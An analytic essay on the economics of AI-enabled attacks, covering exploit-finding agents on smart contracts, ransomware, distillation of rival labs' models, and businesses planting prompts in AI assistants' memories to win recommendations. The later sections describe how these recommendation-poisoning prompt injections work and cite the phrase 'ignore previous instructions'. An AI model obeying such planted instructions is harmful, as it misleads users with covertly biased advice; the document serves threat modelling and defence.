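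In simulated tests on these contracts on October 3, 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 together. Running GPT-5, the cheaper agent, once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per run. That comes to $1,738 per flaw, against average revenue of $1,847, so the profit was $109 per flaw, or $218 in total.

If every other cost is zero, the break-even success rate is the cost of a run divided by the average revenue from a flaw:

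$$s^* = \frac{m}{G} = \frac{1.22}{1847} \approx \frac{1}{1514}$$

To break even, GPT-5 needed to find one exploitable contract in about every 1,500 it scanned, and it found one in every 1,425. If it had found only one flaw of average value, the scan would have lost $1,629. With so few finds, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one contract in 12,000 to one in 400, so we can't tell from this scan whether an attacker who repeated it many times would make or lose money.

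Small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on such a thin margin:

| | Total cost | Total profit | Profit per flaw | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scan as run | $3,476 | $218 | $109 | 1 in 1,514 |
| Each run costs 22% less | $2,711 | $983 | $491 | 1 in 1,941 |
| Half the useless contracts filtered out | $1,739 | $1,955 | $977 | 1 in 1,514 |
| Both changes | $1,357 | $2,337 | $1,169 | 1 in 1,941 |

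A 22% fall in cost makes the profit four and a half times as large. Filtering increases profit even more by raising the success rate to about one in 713. It doesn't change the break-even rate, because each run still costs $1.22.

The 22% comes from Xiao and colleagues, who found that each new generation of Claude needed on average 22% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) to produce a successful exploit. This is weak evidence about the cost of the whole scan, because nearly all the money went on runs that found nothing, and those runs may not get cheaper at the same rate. The scan's cost also depends on the price per token, which AI companies can change.

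The filtering example assumes that the filter is free and keeps both vulnerable contracts. If it removed one of them by mistake, the average total profit would be $109, half of what the attacker would have made without the filter. Still, Xiao and colleagues used only simple filters and consider their costs a rough upper bound, so an attacker could probably do better.

### Rescuers and rival attackers

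Other people acted on both flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money that the first flaw put at risk, an anonymous rescuer recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agent found the second flaw, a real attacker independently exploited it and took about $1,000. A thief who ran the same scan but acted too slowly would have paid the full $3,476 and earned nothing.

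Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, include this competition in their estimate. They imagine an attacker and a defender who scan the same contracts with the same tool, so that each has an even chance of reaching a flaw first. The attacker's expected profit from scanning one contract is

$$\frac{\rho V}{2} - c$$

where $\rho$ is the share of contracts that are exploitable, $V$ is the value of an exploit and $c$ is the cost of a scan. The attacker breaks even when $V = 2c/\rho$.

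At $3 per scan and one exploitable contract in 1,000, the break-even value is $6,000 for an attacker and $60,000 for a defender who earns a 10% bounty. Both thresholds are somewhat optimistic. OpenAI's o3-pro, the model behind the $3 figure, cost an average of $3.59 per run in Gervais and Zhou's own tests, which would raise the attacker's threshold to about $7,200. The formula also assumes that one side always finds the flaw, but o3-pro succeeded in only 54% of its runs on contracts known to be exploitable.

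By the same reasoning, GPT-5's scan would be unprofitable if the attacker had one equally fast rival. The attacker could expect to win only half the revenue, so the flaws would have to be worth an average of $3,476 each to cover the cost, and they averaged $1,847.

Delay matters even without a rival scanner. Gervais and Zhou took 19 past thefts for which they could establish how long the flaw had existed before someone exploited it, and simulated starting the search at different times. The chance that o3-pro would produce an exploit before the historical attack fell from 46.5% with an immediate start to 27.0% after a day and 21.0% after a week. (Their abstract gives a much steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the first range ignores whether the model finds an exploit at all.)

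The amount an attack can earn also changes over time. The first of the two flaws GPT-5's scan found was worth about $2,500 in October 2025. In June, when the contract's token had more money behind it, the same flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000, enough to pay for the scan five times.

### What the $109 leaves out

Besides the effect of rivals, the $109 leaves out the cost of building the software that runs the agent, connects it to the simulated blockchain and checks its results. If that work cost $5,000, an attacker would need 23 equally profitable scans to recover it. An attacker who could download suitable tools would pay less. Xiao and colleagues have published their benchmark, arguing that attackers already have strong reasons to build such tools and that defenders need them too.

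Laundering the money would also cost something, and a fee of 6% of the revenue would wipe out the profit. So would a one-in-a-thousand chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $218,000 to avoid. An attacker who could earn $50 an hour elsewhere would make less from the scan than from that work if the scan took four and a half hours of their time.

Xiao and colleagues describe the scan as a proof of concept that profitable autonomous exploitation is technically feasible. That is fair if "profitable" means that the agent took in enough to cover the cost of running the model. The scan is much weaker evidence that a criminal could have made a living this way in October 2025, because the profit was too small to cover any of the other costs. Those costs would matter far less to an attacker whose agent found a contract holding a million dollars, so the estimate depends heavily on how often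 such contracts occur.

### Results from newer models

Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on an updated SCONE-bench with 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next best model. Simulated revenue had doubled about every 1.3 months from one frontier model to the next in the 2025 study, but Cheng and colleagues put the doubling time at 0.7 months for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5.

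That growth rate may depend heavily on one of the 12 exploits, which involved the Truebit contract. The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026) reports that thieves took $26.44 million in the real attack. If Mythos Preview took about as much in simulation, Truebit would account for three quarters of its total. Opus 4.7 was the only other model that could exploit the contract, so the older models earned nothing from what may have been the most lucrative exploit.

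Other researchers have built larger tests. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a benchmark based on 117 selected flaws in smart contracts. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) note that agents exploited 72.2% of a chosen subset. They also note that the flaws came from audit contests whose results were public before any of the models were released, so the models may have seen them in training. The 72.2% figure would also be wrong for $s$ in an estimate of a blind search, because it measures success on contracts already known to have a flaw. *CyberChainBench* (2026) covers 541 real incidents on nine blockchains and scores agents by profit, which avoids the weakness of success rates, but its contracts had also already been exploited.

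Updating the $109 figure would require scanning mostly flawless contracts again and recording the cost of failed runs. The result could be very different. At GPT-5's cost per run and average revenue per flaw, a model that found one exploitable contract in every 500 would have made about $7,000 from the same list.

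## Revising the estimate when AI makes attacks cheaper

When AI lowers one of an attacker's costs, the number of attacks may rise a lot, a little or not at all, depending on whether that cost was holding the attacker back.

Suppose a program has 1,000 users, an attacker could make $3 from each of them, and writing the exploit costs $5,000. The attack would lose $2,000, so nobody carries it out. If AI cuts the cost of the exploit to $500, the attack makes a profit of $2,500, and the program's users are no longer safe.

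Suppose a ransomware gang takes an average of $30,000 from each victim, pays $1,000 for access to each network, and has enough negotiators for 20 victims a month. If AI cuts the price of access to $50, the gang saves $19,000 a month on a monthly income of $600,000. It still attacks only 20 victims a month, because its negotiators can't handle more.

The profit formula covers the little-used program, but it misses the gang's problem because it puts no limit on the number of attempts. An analyst can add one:

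$$N_{\max} = \min(q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n)$$

Here $q_i$ is the number of attacks a month that the attacker's supply of input $i$ can support. If the gang can get into 500 networks a month but negotiate with only 20 victims, $N_{\max}$ is 20, and cheaper access doesn't change it.

### Many victims or tailored attacks

Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have had to choose between breadth and depth because they could almost never afford to study a million people individually. Ransomware suits broad attacks because nearly everyone wants their files back, so the attacker needs to know very little about each victim. Many people might pay more to keep a secret in their messages private, but finding that secret used to take a person's time.

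Cheap language models weaken the case for this choice. They make it affordable to look for flaws in software with few users, and they can help attackers go through a victim's stored data and decide what to demand money for.

Attackers have mostly ignored little-used software because the fixed cost of an exploit doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably much cheaper than one for a program with ten million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper. To see whether a model could change this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these reports by hand and confirmed 19, three of which were serious. One extension fetched instructions from a web address whose registration had lapsed, so anyone who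 bought it could have attacked all the extension's users.

Running the model cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw. But people had to check the reports, since the model could not build and test working exploits. If each check took an hour at $50 an hour, checking would have cost $2,700, ten times as much as running the model, bringing the total to $990 per serious flaw. Each extension had at most 1,000 users, so an attacker would have needed to make about a dollar from every user to break even. Because checking made up most of the cost, a model that could check its own reports would have saved an attacker far more than a cheaper model would. The agents that later attacked smart contracts in simulation already did their own checking.

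### What a model finds in stolen email

To study tailored extortion, Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails to and from 150 employees of the energy company Enron, looking first for passwords. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data found slightly more than 300, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its flags were correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest suitable language models cost between $60 and $100.

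The average cost per password was therefore 10 to 17 cents with a model and about half a cent with the older tool. But an attacker deciding whether to use the model should compare the extra cost with the extra passwords. Carlini and colleagues calculate that using the model is worthwhile if a password is worth more than 40 cents. Their rounded figures give a somewhat lower break-even point of 20 to 33 cents, because the model finds about 300 more passwords for an extra $58.50 to $98.50. They also assume that removing false positives costs nothing, which favours the older tool because it produces more of them.

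Next they asked a more expensive model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe everyone each employee was writing to. From one man's emails, it correctly inferred that he was married and having an affair with a colleague. A keyword search would not reliably find this, because the evidence was spread over many ordinary messages. Processing all the emails this way would have cost several thousand dollars. If it cost $3,000 and one blackmail victim in four paid, the attacker would have to demand $12,000 to break even on that one secret.

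The other tests by Carlini and colleagues had very different costs per find:

| What the model searched | Cost of running the model | What it found | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, for passwords | $60–$100 | Over 600 passwords | 10–17 cents |
| 680 Enron audio recordings | Up to $15 | Three incriminating conversations | About $5 |
| 200 browser extensions | $270 | Three serious flaws | $90 |
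| A million random images from the web | About $10,000 | 12 with real financial information | About $830 |

The recordings came from a company notorious for fraud, while the images came from arbitrary sources. An attacker who already knows whose files are worth reading will therefore pay much less for each useful item found than one who reads everything.

The 40-cent figure is based on models and prices from early 2025 and on emails more than 20 years old. People send passwords by email less often now, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so the figure shouldn't go into a current threat model. The method of calculating it still works, and model prices have tended to fall quickly. GPT-4o mini, one of the cheap models in the test, cost less than a hundredth of what the original GPT-4 had cost at launch and was better at finding passwords.

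Models also make it cheaper to attack people who don't share the attacker's language. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails, the older tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth as many as in English. The model's results varied by about 6% between languages. People whose language gave them some protection from foreign thieves may therefore lose that protection.

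### The case that access was never scarce

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl are more sceptical in *Beyond the Hype*, an August 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They argue that cybercriminals rarely innovate for the sake of it. So many organisations are poorly defended that gangs effectively never run out of victims, and a gang whose phishing emails still work has little reason to spend time on something new and take the risks involved. Gangs change their methods when their income falls or when a change will clearly raise it.

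Lyne and MacColl's main evidence is the history of ransomware. The attacks that became common in the late 2010s used many of the same techniques as banking malware from nearly a decade earlier. Lyne and MacColl attribute the growth to changes in the business. Gangs switched from targeting individuals to targeting organisations, which could pay more, and had people run each attack and adjust the demand to the victim. They divided the work among specialists, organised themselves more like companies, and built brands so that victims would trust them to keep a bargain. Cryptocurrency gave them a cheap and reliable way to cash out.

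If access isn't scarce, many new software flaws should make little difference to the number of ransomware victims. When a gang called Cl0p used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from over a thousand organisations at once, there were signs that it struggled to deal with them all, as the gang with 20 negotiators would.

The argument is stronger on access than on labour. Ransomware grew partly because people began to study each victim and choose what to steal and how much to demand. Carlini and colleagues expect models to take over this work. If Cl0p had too many victims to handle, a model that could sort stolen files and draft replies might have helped it more than another flaw to exploit.

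The two accounts still lead to different expectations:

| | Carlini and colleagues | Lyne and MacColl |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | Attackers exploit more of them, including in programs with few users | More flaws make little difference to ransomware |
| Extortion | Demands increasingly depend on what a model finds in each victim's files | Gangs keep their methods while those methods pay |
| What would count against them | AI gets cheaper, but attackers stay with popular software and generic demands | Gangs adopt AI agents widely while their old methods are still profitable |

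### More flaws, and more exploited flaws

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company, had counted 100,222 newly published software flaws in 2026 by November 13, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. VulnCheck also catalogues the flaws that attackers have used, and their share of the total has stayed near 1.4%.

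Even if attackers exploit a constant share of flaws, the number of exploited flaws still rises in proportion to the total. At a share of 1.4%, defenders would have 700 exploited flaws to deal with out of 50,000, and 1,400 out of 100,000.

The actual increase was smaller because the share had already fallen, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports 884 newly exploited flaws for all of 2025. By mid-November 2026 there were already 1,363, or 54% more.

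Most of that rise seems to be recent. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, only 10% more than in the previous six months, and called the effect of AI "real but modest". If VulnCheck counted the later figure in the same way, another 868 followed in the next four and a half months, raising the rate from about 80 a month to about 190. Some of that increase may be because VulnCheck has been expanding its detection, but the half-year report is now out of date.

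The 1.4% is also an imperfect measure of attackers' behaviour. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because more organisations may now issue official numbers for flaws, which raises the total without any change in the software. Attackers also often take months to use a flaw, so they have not had time to exploit many of those published in 2026. The catalogue lists each flaw only once, regardless of how many companies are attacked through it.

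Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for other flaws. The affected products included Windows and Linux, so AI is no longer limited to the easy flaws in obscure programs that Carlini and colleagues thought it could find in early 2025.

*Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports monthly averages from Google's researchers that give a clue about which cost has fallen. Exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 between January and August 2026, while zero-days, which attackers use before the software's maker knows about them, rose only from eight to 11. Exploited flaws that were already public therefore rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google's counts are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the exact ratio means little, but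 most of the growth came from flaws that defenders could in principle have patched.

A plausible explanation, which the researchers offer cautiously, is that attackers use AI to compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed and write an exploit to use against anyone who hasn't installed it. This lowers the fixed cost that made mass attackers in the work-averse model wait so long before adopting new exploits. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a case in which an AI agent built by a security company found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were doing so within seven.

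There is less evidence about software with few users. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on a specialised program for medical records. VulnCheck set up decoy copies after dozens of new flaws became public in November, and attackers were exploiting five flaws within 24 hours. But an estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, so it is hardly obscure. Attackers were also selective, using only eight of its flaws although more than 100 appeared that month. It is unclear from the attacks whether AI helped.

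### Cheap break-ins and reluctant payers

The price of a break-in has fallen too. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that a hacker set AI agents on more than 1,200 websites in late September 2026 and left them to work for a few weeks. The agents got into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, for about $5,000 in model costs. Roughly 8% of attempts succeeded, at a cost of about $4 per attempt and $50 per success.

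That figure is a cost, and the attacker's profit also depends on what the access is worth. In Galinkin's estimate for ransomware, cutting the price of access from $400 to $50 lowers the break-even ransom only from $13,889 to about $12,700. This hardly matters, because the average payment was many times larger. If the share of victims who pay fell from Galinkin's 56% to 28%, the break-even ransom would double to about $27,800 and the gang's income per attack would halve.

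Payment rates do seem to have dropped about that far. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) collects the recent figures. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, found about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025, 8% less than the year before, although claimed attacks rose by about half. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by nearly 40%. About 28% of victims paid, a record low. In the cases that the security company GuidePoint negotiated in the third quarter of 2026, fewer than 21% did.

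Survey results differ from these figures, as they did when Galinkin wrote. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports a survey in which 54% of victims worldwide paid. The tracked payments deserve more weight because they don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey, although Chainalysis can only count payments it recognises.

Gangs may be attacking more because each attack costs them less, or because they need more victims to earn what they used to. The rise in attacks and fall in income fit both explanations, but they fit poorly with any forecast that cheaper access alone will make ransomware more lucrative.

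Cl0p's record supports the same conclusion. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) reviews the gang's practice of buying an exploit for widely used software, stealing data from everyone exposed to it and threatening to publish the data. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, estimates that nearly 25% of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021. The exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and the gang probably made tens of millions. An AI that supplied the exploit free would have raised the gang's profit by a few percent at most. By the fifth campaign, in late 2025, the gang still had plenty of stolen data, but the threat to publish it had become much less effective.

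Lyne and MacColl expect gangs to innovate when their income falls, and some gangs have changed their methods. In October 2026, Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* warned senior partners at law firms that several groups were studying their profile pages and preparing emails and phone calls for each of them. Coveware expected the campaign to reach most of America's 100 largest law firms. This combination of many targets and personal tailoring is close to what Carlini and colleagues predicted. But Coveware stresses that the groups are not using sophisticated technical methods, and a patient caller with a list of partners could do the same work without an AI model.

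AI has so far mostly helped with the early stages of attacks. SC Media reports that criminals use it to write more convincing phishing emails and research victims, and much less in the ransomware itself. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, describes AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 as more visible but mostly an addition to established methods. According to Lyne and MacColl, even in JADEPUFFER, a reported case of ransomware run by an AI agent, a person chose the targets and built the infrastructure.

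For ransomware, the evidence favours Lyne and MacColl, because the main constraint on attackers is the shortage of victims who will pay. Carlini and colleagues seem right that cheaper exploits mean more exploited flaws, though attackers have not clearly moved to software with very few users. Their prediction about tailored extortion is still unresolved. Victims who would ignore a generic threat might pay if a model found the right secret, which would ease that shortage. But individuals can pay far less than companies, and victims have learned that thieves may keep the data even after being paid for their silence.

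In some crimes, the attacker doesn't need anyone to agree to pay, so a shortage of willing payers doesn't limit them. Forlini also describes an October attack on OpenCode, an AI coding service, in which an AI agent broke into customers' accounts and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. In an attack like that, cashing out is almost part of the break-in, so cheaper break-ins should lead fairly directly to more theft. A company that sells access to an AI assistant should expect the same, because anyone who wants to run a model at someone else's expense can use a stolen account immediately.

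### Redoing the calculation

The revision takes three steps. The analyst lists everything the attacker needs, finds the input that limits the number or profitability of attacks, and asks whether AI makes that input cheaper or more plentiful. For ransomware against companies in late 2026, the result might look like this:

| Input | Is it scarce? | Does AI cheapen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to networks | No, gangs can have more than they can use | Yes, a lot |
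| Ransomware | No, it is reusable and often cheap | Somewhat |
| People to study victims and negotiate | Sometimes, especially after a mass theft | Probably |
| Victims who will pay | Yes | Only if tailored demands persuade more of them |
| Cash-out | Less than before cryptocurrency | Not much |

The estimated number of attacks should barely change if AI lowers the cost only of inputs that were already plentiful. Making the scarce input cheaper should raise the estimate, but only until another input runs short. The analyst should also reconsider attacks that the old threat model dismissed as unprofitable, because a lower fixed cost can make them profitable, and no record of past attacks will include them.

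The scam gang that uses the AI assistant to write its messages can gain much less than the increase in each worker's output suggests. Suppose ten workers each handle 20 conversations a day, and one conversation in 100 ends in a payment. The gang collects two payments a day, and the bank accounts it opens under false names can receive five a day before the banks notice. With the assistant, each worker can handle 200 conversations a day, enough for 20 payments in total, but the gang can still collect only five. The assistant's uplift, the increase in the gang's success from using AI, is therefore a factor of 2.5, not ten. To collect the other 15 payments, the gang needs more bank accounts, so the analyst next asks whether AI also makes it easier to open accounts under false names.

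## Counting rival companies and ordinary businesses as adversaries

The attackers in the calculations so far, from ransomware gangs to thieves who scan smart contracts, are criminals. But the profit formula applies to anyone who gains from an attack, including companies that would never call themselves attackers. An analyst who starts with a list of hackers and spies will probably miss these companies, because they don't need to break into anything.

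An analyst can identify economic adversaries by asking who would profit from having the AI assistant's skills and who would profit from changing its answers. Rival developers would like a model that can do what the assistant does, and they can train one on answers they buy. Almost any business would like the assistant to recommend what it sells.

### Why copying can cost less than developing

In distillation, developers train one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). They often distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that training a model with eight billion parameters from scratch takes about 1.2 million hours on a single AI chip, while its distilled counterpart takes about 622. The 622 hours can't include training the teacher. A rival that copies another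 company's model doesn't have to pay for that training, which makes copying very attractive.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports a smaller saving. The developers of Apertus distilled their eight-billion-parameter model into a family of smaller ones, using between a half and a tenth of the computing that comparable small models had needed. The whole family took less than 12% of the computing used for the original.

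These developers had an advantage that a rival usually lacks. They trained the students on the scores the teacher gave to each possible next word, whereas someone who buys answers normally gets only the words. Still, a rival who buys answers avoids paying for much of the research behind them, including the experiments that failed. Its expected profit from copying is roughly

$$\Pi = S - np - T - L$$

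where $S$ is what it saves on research and gains by releasing its model sooner, $n$ is the number of answers, $p$ is the price of each, $T$ is the cost of sorting the answers and training on them, and $L$ is again the expected loss from punishment. For example, 13 million answers at an assumed five cents each cost $650,000. If $T$ is $2 million and $S$ is $20 million, copying is profitable unless $L$ exceeds $17.35 million.

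The rival also pays for each answer only once. A former engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba explains in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, that a team can get an American model to answer a hard question and then use the answer repeatedly in training.

### What Anthropic and the US agencies allege

Anthropic made the most detailed public accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). The company says three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell in China.

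| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of software tools |

The developers accessed Anthropic's models through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one replaced it.

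Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. We would expect this from a copier who weighs effort against gain, since a better model gives more valuable answers for about the same effort. But plenty of honest customers also switch to new models quickly, so the switch alone would not identify a distiller.

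MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a rival gains. AsiaOne describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a large Alibaba model further. DeepSeek had 30 times as many exchanges as those researchers had o1 answers. DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers in some exchanges, and a developer can use such grades as the reward signal when training its own model.

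Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic competes with all three developers and cites the episode to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so it has an interest in presenting the campaigns as important. This gives more reason to doubt its claims about how much the developers gained than to doubt its counts.

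In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three developers that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said all six had been extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it had considerably shortened development and reduced its cost.

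According to the advisory, the companies also save money on answers by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee and nothing extra for each answer until they reach the usage limit, so $p$ can be well below the normal price per request.

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek may have paid little for that data. Even at ten cents each, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted would have cost $15,000, though DeepSeek allegedly used other companies' models too. The larger omission is what American companies spent on the research that made their models' answers useful.

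The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about eight months after DeepSeek first released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory is not a reliable source on which models were distilled to train which others.

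### A common technique and a disputed share

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers worldwide use it. Anthropic and the agencies call it a legitimate method, but they object to rivals who take a model's answers without permission and hide who they are. OpenAI's terms restrict customers' use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission.

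Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Much of this was done openly. In 2025, for instance, Alibaba's researchers published a paper describing how they had used OpenAI's models to generate training material in several languages. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, but they don't tell companies to distil American models.

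At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned that some of this activity could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no specific commitments, according to a US official who knew about the exchange.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne adds that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and that developers who distil still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could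 discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

The answer matters a lot for export controls, but the assistant company doesn't need it to decide whether to include rivals in its threat model. If a rival spends $500 million on a new model and distillation saves only 4% of that, the rival still saves $20 million, the same as in the earlier example. Distillation could therefore be very profitable even if it is a minor part of the rival's success.

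### Hidden requests for a recommendation

Businesses that want an AI assistant to recommend them want to influence what it tells its users, but they don't need its skills. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were planting instructions in AI assistants' memories. The researchers named this practice AI recommendation poisoning.

The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on the company's website. Clicking it opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requests the page summary the visitor expects, but also instructs the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants can store such instructions and apply them in later conversations. If the visitor asks for advice on the same subject weeks later, the answer may favour the company without the visitor knowing why.

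Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One of the companies sold security products. All the prompts came from real businesses, not hackers or scammers. Free software made the buttons easy to add, and its suppliers advertised it as a way for businesses to become more visible to AI models.

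An economic attacker model includes an event-planning service that wants more customers, because the attack costs it so little. A conventional list of attackers would leave it out. Suppose adding the button takes one hour of an employee's time at $50, 10,000 visitors click it, and each new customer is worth $100. The company breaks even on average if one click in 20,000 brings in a customer.

### How often the poisoning works

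Microsoft's researchers counted prompts they found in links that people had sent by email, so their count is not an estimate of how many exist on the web. They did not measure how often the assistants obeyed the prompts or whether the companies earned anything from them. They said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred in Microsoft's own assistant.

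*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched much more widely. The researchers collected 15,387 instructions aimed at AI systems from 1.2 billion web addresses and two further databases. Website operators had placed most of these on their own sites. Only 1,521, on 139 hosts, tried to manipulate reputations, for example by telling a model to give only a positive review. Far more tried to disrupt AI systems or stop them from reusing the site's content. When the researchers tested a sample on 13 models, the models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, and only 0.2–1.1% when the text they received kept the structure of the web page.

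These rates may understate how often Microsoft's buttons work. Khodayari and colleagues tested instructions inside a page that the model was summarizing, whereas the button puts the instruction in the user's own request, which an assistant should be more likely to follow. Their search also relied on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would probably miss a polite request to remember a company. Even if the buttons worked only 0.2% of the time, 10,000 clicks would influence 20 assistants, and the company in the example would recover its costs if one in 40 of those assistants brought in a customer.

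Poisoning can also backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for recommendations. Four of the documents were about a little-known Edifier product, and Paeng added a hidden instruction to one of those four. The table shows how often models ranked the product first or second.

| Model | No instruction | Hidden instruction in one document |
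|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% |

Paeng attributes the declines to safety training, which seems to make the larger Claude models avoid the whole brand when they detect an instruction. Opus chose the product 28% of the time without the document, but never in 50 attempts when the document contained the hidden instruction, exaggerated praise and false rankings.

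A company that doesn't know which assistant its customers use therefore takes a risk. Suppose that they all use either GPT-4o-mini, where the instruction adds 23 percentage points, or Opus, where it costs 46. On average, the company gains only if more than two thirds of them use GPT-4o-mini. (A rival could also exploit the effect by planting an instruction in the company's documents, which would be sabotage.)

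The same experiment suggests that businesses might turn to praise and false rankings if hidden instructions stop working. With the praise and false rankings but no instruction, Sonnet's rate rose from 26% to 70%. Opus's rose from 54% to 66%, a difference small enough to be chance. A defence that looks only for commands would miss this sort of text, which resembles ordinary marketing.

In China, businesses already pay for something similar. A television exposé in March 2026 showed that some agencies were inventing reviews and experts to get products into AI answers, and that a made-up smart bracelet had appeared in AI recommendations. Three months later, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that the trade had never stopped and that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Many of the buyers are small or new brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms. Sellers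 of health products and cosmetics are also keen, because their margins are high and their industry standards are less settled. This fits an economic model well, since $G$ is large for high-margin products and paying an agency may cost less than the alternatives.

The agencies ask an AI the same question before and after their work, and treat the job as mostly done if it starts mentioning the brand. So there is good evidence that businesses expect to profit and that assistants can be influenced, but not much evidence of how many extra sales result.

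### What changes in the threat model

A rival that buys answers, or a business that adds a button, uses the assistant in ways its developer routinely permits. Anthropic's example of a distillation prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as many customers might. The 24,000 accounts Anthropic reported averaged roughly 700 exchanges each. An office worker who asks 30 questions a day would reach that total in about five weeks.

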